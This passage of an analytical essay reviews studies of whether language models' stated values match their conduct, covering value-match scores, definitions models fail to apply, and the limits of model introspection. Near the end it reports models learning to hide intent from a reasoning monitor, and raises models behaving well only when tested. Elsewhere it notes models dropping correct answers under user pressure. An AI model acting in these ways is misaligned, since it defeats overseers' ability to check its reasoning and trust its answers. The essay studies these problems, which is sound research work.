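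The researchers scored the match between stated and expressed values from 0 to 1. They ran four models on the same 500 requests:

| Model | Replying at once | Replying after reasoning | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |

Reasoning lowered the match in three models and raised it in one. All four changes are small but larger than chance would easily explain.

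Rakshit and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's reasoning often mentioned stimulation, power and achievement, but its replies didn't reflect them. Security and universalism, which covers fairness and concern for people in general, were more likely to carry over into the reply. They use the term "pseudo-deliberation" for reasoning that looks principled but isn't followed by matching conduct. This looks more like akrasia than anything in the questionnaire study, since a consideration appears in the reasoning and then has no effect.

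But a good adviser also leaves out some of what she considered. She may ask herself whether a man would enjoy the excitement of leaving his job, decide that his debts matter more, and say nothing about excitement. The scoring makes this look like a failure because it counts silence about a value as neutrality. A model that says "encourage" about seven values and then writes a short reply about three of them gets four mismatches. The researchers would need to know whether the reply went against the conclusion of the reasoning, and a list of the values mentioned doesn't show that.

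It is also uncertain whether the written reasoning produces the reply. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, studied the reasons that models give for their choices. They asked four families of models to choose between two options, such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. They used the choices on 400 problems to estimate each attribute's weight. An attribute's contribution to a choice is its weight multiplied by the difference between the two options' ratings on it. If efficacy has a weight of 1.2 and one drug is rated one level better, efficacy adds 1.2 in that drug's favour. They treated the attribute that contributed most to the predicted choice as the one that drove it.

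The weights predicted the models' choices on 100 new problems 80.4 per cent of the time, but the attribute that a model named as most important matched the one estimated to have influenced its choice most only 61.0 per cent of the time. Some of these mismatches are harmless, since two attributes can contribute almost equally. Carruthers thinks people also interpret themselves when they explain what they want, so the gap between choices and explanations may not be unique to machines.

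With built-in reasoning switched on, the attribute a model named was a better match for the one that drove its choices in three of the four model families, and this held for drugs, policies and software. The match was worse in the fourth family, where the researchers had to compare two separately trained versions of the model. These results don't contradict those of Rakshit and colleagues, who asked a different question and prompted the reasoning themselves. Together, the two sets of results make it hard to generalize about whether reasoning brings what models say closer to what they choose.

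Rakshit and colleagues also tried to repair the mismatch. An auditing program compared GPT-4o's reply with the model's stated values and had the reply rewritten, which raised the match from 0.451 to 0.539 after one round and 0.577 after two. Correcting only the reasoning barely raised the match, from 0.432 to 0.444 after two rounds. The auditor detected values with the same method as the final scoring, so part of the gain may come from tailoring replies to that method. However, human judges who didn't know which replies had been rewritten also preferred the rewritten ones in 65 to 68 per cent of comparisons, excluding ties.

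This differs from the test of showing Anna the problem because the auditor is present for every reply. If a colleague edited Anna's words before each meeting, she would stop humiliating people under all three explanations, so the change would not help show which one is correct.

### Defining a concept and failing to use it

The evidence for B is stronger, at least for concepts unrelated to ethics. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. The researchers then asked them to recognise and produce examples of the concepts they had defined correctly, and to edit passages into examples or non-examples. The models got 40 per cent of the producing and editing tasks wrong. They also got a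 little over a quarter of the yes-or-no recognition questions wrong, which the paper reports as an error rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 is as bad as guessing.

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme, then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it said that the word didn't rhyme.

Mancoridis and colleagues explain that an exam can test a student with only a few questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. A student who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku, so one good question will reveal it. If models can go wrong in ways no person would, a right answer to that question is much weaker evidence that they understand haiku.

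The contrast with people is less sharp than this, because the unseeing Anna also explains humiliation well and misclassifies her own meetings. The paper gives examples of errors that people who understood the concept wouldn't make, but it doesn't report how a group of people did on the same tasks, and people who can define the sunk-cost fallacy surely don't always spot it. The pattern of errors does seem different. Anna consistently misses quiet humiliation, while the models sometimes contradicted themselves. In about 11 per cent of cases on average, with large differences between models, a model asked in a separate conversation whether its own example fit the concept gave an answer that contradicted what it had set out to write. Anna may have a narrower version of the concept, but it is less clear that someone who disagrees with herself about the same case has any one version of it.

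The models in that study are old, but later work finds related gaps. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models say what a character in a story knows or thinks with how well they use this to predict or judge what the character does. On one set of stories, the gap ranged from 21.0 to 71.9 percentage points. The largest was for a Llama model that was right about the character's state of mind 99.4 per cent of the time but right about behaviour only 27.5 per cent. Help closed part of the gap, so the models didn't simply lack the ability.

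*KLEAR* (2026), a test of models in Korean, separates not knowing something from not applying it. Supplying the missing knowledge removed most errors on questions of moderate difficulty, and seven of the eight models then scored at least 83.3 per cent on them. On questions that demanded more application, scores with the same help ranged from 62.7 to 94.3 per cent. Telling the models how the knowledge applied raised those scores by a further 2.9 to 15.3 points. This is a fairly clean way to show a model what it missed, and the researchers could do something similar with values. They could give a model the rule against humiliation, then tell it that a person can humiliate someone in a calm voice, and see which changes its advice to managers.

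Even then, success would count against C only if the change lasted and spread to cases that nobody had mentioned. Anna remembers Tuesday's conversation at next Monday's meeting. A model usually starts a new conversation with no memory of the last one, unless its developers store the correction or train the model further. And training on thousands of corrected examples might give a model a new habit, so its later good behaviour wouldn't show that the value was there all along.

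### Whether "akrasia" and "sincerity" apply to a language model

Akrasia and sincerity both require beliefs, and nobody has established that language models have any. A mismatch between two outputs isn't enough to show that they do, since the outputs could be like the lines of Aristotle's actor, who can contradict in the second act what he said in the first without changing his mind.

*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) considers what it would take for an AI agent to believe something while also believing that it isn't justified in believing it. Suppose a program that checks software concludes that a function has a security flaw. A reliable reviewer warns that investigations like this one usually go wrong. The program accepts the warning but goes on treating the flaw as real. Agolli points out that there are no grounds for calling a model akratic just because it writes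 "the function has a flaw" in answer to one prompt and "my analysis doesn't justify that" in answer to another. The program would also have to use the conclusion as a premise in further reasoning and act on it. Its doubt would have to affect how it reports the conclusion and whether it asks for a check.

Agolli also proposes an experiment. Researchers would first alter whatever internal signal makes the program keep its conclusion, leave the warning unchanged, and see whether the program drops the conclusion without changing its opinion of its own reasoning. They would then leave the signal alone, change the reviewer's track record, and see whether the program's opinion changes while its conclusion stays the same. If both happened, the conclusion and the doubt would have separate grounds, and the program would really have two conflicting states. Neither study of declared and enacted values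 ran an equivalent experiment on a model's values. Both collected answers to different prompts, which is the kind of evidence Agolli thinks insufficient.

Philosophers who, like Schwitzgebel, understand belief as a pattern of dispositions could reasonably say that a model partly holds a value. Freedman and Toni take up his approach when they speak of "superficial belief", since the models' choices were regular enough to predict new ones. But partly holding a value would not make the model's statement of it sincere. A speaker is sincere about a principle if she believes it is hers, so a model would need some view about itself, and its reports about itself would have to depend on that view.

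In practice, it is safer to use narrower terms and say whether a model's stated values predict its choices, whether it applies a rule it can explain, and whether any mismatch depends on pressure. Pressure can stand in for temptation here. Agolli cites studies in which models gave up correct answers when a user challenged them. If a model kept to its stated value in neutral conversations and dropped it only when a user pushed, its pattern would resemble A, whether or not anything in the model resembles Anna's anger.

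A mismatch also doesn't show which side is wrong. Agolli illustrates this with an invented set of 1,000 conclusions that a reliable reviewer has warned about. A program's assessment of its own reasoning is correct for 920 of them. It keeps 101 conclusions that it rates as unjustified, but 57 of these are well founded. If its designers forced it to drop all 101, they would make it worse, even though its assessments are usually correct. Arpaly made a similar point about Emily, whose restlessness was a better guide than her plan to get a doctorate.

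A developer could make a model's words and conduct match either by training it to act on the good values it professes or by teaching it to profess whatever values its conduct already expresses. Both results would get a perfect score on a measure of the gap between words and conduct, so the developer couldn't use that score to distinguish them.

### What the questionnaires measure

A model's questionnaire answers aren't random. When Huang and colleagues also gave their models a Chinese translation, each model's two sets of answers correlated at 0.95 or more. But rewording the instructions affected the answers more than it affected the models' advice. Across five versions of the instructions, scores for declared values varied by 9.3 per cent on average, compared with 2.5 per cent for the advice.

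The versions also didn't all ask for the same thing. One told the model to answer according to how it generally tends to respond to users, which calls for a prediction about its own behaviour that could be right or wrong. Another told it to respond as if it were an individual reflecting on its internal state and preferences, which is close to asking for a performance. Averaging the answers produces a stable profile, but it isn't obvious what that profile describes.

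A model may answer poorly even when a question clearly asks it to describe itself, because models have limited access to their own internal states. Agolli describes an experiment by Lindsey (2025), who inserted the representation of a known concept into a model's internal states and asked the model about them. The most capable models detected the insertion in about 20 per cent of trials under the best conditions. In another study that Agolli reports, a simple classifier reading a model's internal states distinguished the model's right answers from its wrong ones better than the model did when asked (0.85 against 0.74, where guessing scores 0.5). If a model often can't report whether its answer is right, we have little reason to trust its report of what it values.

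So questionnaires mainly measure how a model answers when someone asks about values in a certain way. Those answers are worth knowing because many people will ask, but they are weak evidence of what will guide the model when it books a trip, advises a manager or edits a company's records. The human result of 0.41 suggests that people's answers may not be much better evidence of their choices, although people can at least be asked about their recent behavior.

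One improvement is to make models carry out the tasks they choose. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports a study that did this with twenty models from ten providers. The models had broadly similar preferences, for example for questions that called for explaining a concept or solving a technical problem. Doing a chosen task is closer to conduct than ticking a box. But having to do a dull job matters to Anna because she minds dull jobs, and it isn't known whether a model minds anything. A model's preference for one kind of task over another is also weak evidence of whether it would keep a principle that got in the way of a task.

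The colleague's observations suggest a more demanding test, in which researchers take one value that a model professes and vary how strongly the situation pushes against it. They could also include cases unlike any its makers probably trained it on, and explain a mistake once to see whether the correction carries over to new cases. The private call with the contractors is the hardest part to copy, because a model that could tell tests from ordinary use might behave well only in tests. Training can make this worse. Agolli cites work in which developers trained a model against a monitor that read its reasoning. The model eventually learned to hide its intent, so a researcher who saw only the monitored reasoning would have concluded that the training had worked.
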